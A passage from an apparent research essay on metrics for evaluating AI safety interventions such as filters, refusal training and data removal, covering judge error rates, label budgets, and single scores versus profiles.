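| No safeguards | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Returns nothing | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Gibberish | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fluent wrong answers | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keyword filter | 40% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the data | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If the code includes blank replies, the metric is right about five of the seven systems. It could reasonably be used to compare a refusing model with a filter, but not to compare either one with a model that lacks the knowledge or gives false answers. If the code drops blank replies, the filter scores as badly as a system with no safeguards, and comparing it with any other system is pointless.

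Multiplying the score by 1 for a procedure that works and 0 for one that doesn't would correct the two remaining errors, but someone has to know which procedures work. The specialist who checked the *Fool's Gold* results found fatal flaws in about 40% of the answers that the automated judge had passed, so adding the factor to the formula isn't enough.

The next step is therefore to measure the judge's errors separately for each class of intervention. To estimate a false positive rate of about 10% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs about 140 expert-labeled harmless replies from that class. Estimating a true positive rate of about 90% with the same precision takes a similar number of harmful replies. Five classes therefore require about 1,400 labels. A good defense produces few harmful replies to label, so evaluators may have to use a weakened version of it, such as a filter with a higher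 blocking threshold. The estimated error rate applies to the original defense only if the weakened version produces replies in the same style.

Evaluators can also use these error rates to tell which differences are too small to trust. If the judge's false positive rates for two good defenses are 4 points apart, an evaluator shouldn't conclude that one is better from a 3-point difference in ASR.

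Finally, the evaluator should state where the metric is undefined or can't change. A note such as "undefined for systems that return no text" is more useful than a dash in a results table. The statement should name both the intervention and its aim, because a metric that suits capability removal can be wrong for data deletion.

A metric can pass all these checks without being invariant, because its designers can patch it for each known case, for instance by counting every reply shorter than ten characters as a refusal. That patch would handle a blank reply but might fail with a filter that returns a full sentence. It would help if someone other than the designers built some of the reference systems and kept them private. Real products also combine interventions, so the reference systems should eventually include mixtures, such as a partly damaged model behind a filter.

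### One number or a profile?

One could object that searching for an invariant number is a mistake, because a single score can't describe systems that differ in so many ways. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) make a milder version of this argument in *Machine Psychometrics*. They would keep benchmarks but add profiles, which might show that one model is more accurate than another but easier to sway. They work for an AI company and mostly propose their profile rather than show that it works, but the objection is serious.

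It is strongest against scores that combine several qualities. *Position* points out that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a plain average gives law almost six times as much weight for no good reason. An overall safety score also has to weigh harmful help against refusals, false alarms and broken replies. Interventions move replies between these categories, so the weights can determine which intervention scores best.

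The objection is weaker against a narrow quantity such as the share of requests that get working harmful help, which is defined the same way for every system but is hard to measure accurately. Some evidence also suggests that one number can summarize safety across different kinds of harm. In the language study, models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse others, and the main statistical factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' cutoff of 3.

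But that pattern may depend on the intervention. Zhang and colleagues suggest it arises because models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. A keyword filter or a model trained without biology data has no such mechanism, and could be very safe on one subject and unsafe on another. Adding such systems to the study might reveal more than one dimension.

A profile also needs invariance, because each entry has to mean the same thing for every system. A judge that sorts replies into harmful help, safe help, refusals and broken text can make 12 kinds of error, compared with two for a judge that only separates harmful from harmless. Each of the 12 error rates could vary between interventions, so a trustworthy profile needs more expert labels than a single rate does.

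Someone also has to choose a system. Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter lets through 4 harmful answers and blocks 1,980 harmless requests, while a weight edit lets through 6 harmful answers and blocks 198 harmless requests. The filter prevents 2 more harmful answers but blocks 1,782 more harmless requests, so it is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than 891 blocked harmless requests. That could easily be true for help with a biological weapon, and is probably false for a rude joke. Developers can make that judgment for their own product if they have a profile, but not if they have only a combined score, because the score's formula already fixes how much each kind of error counts.
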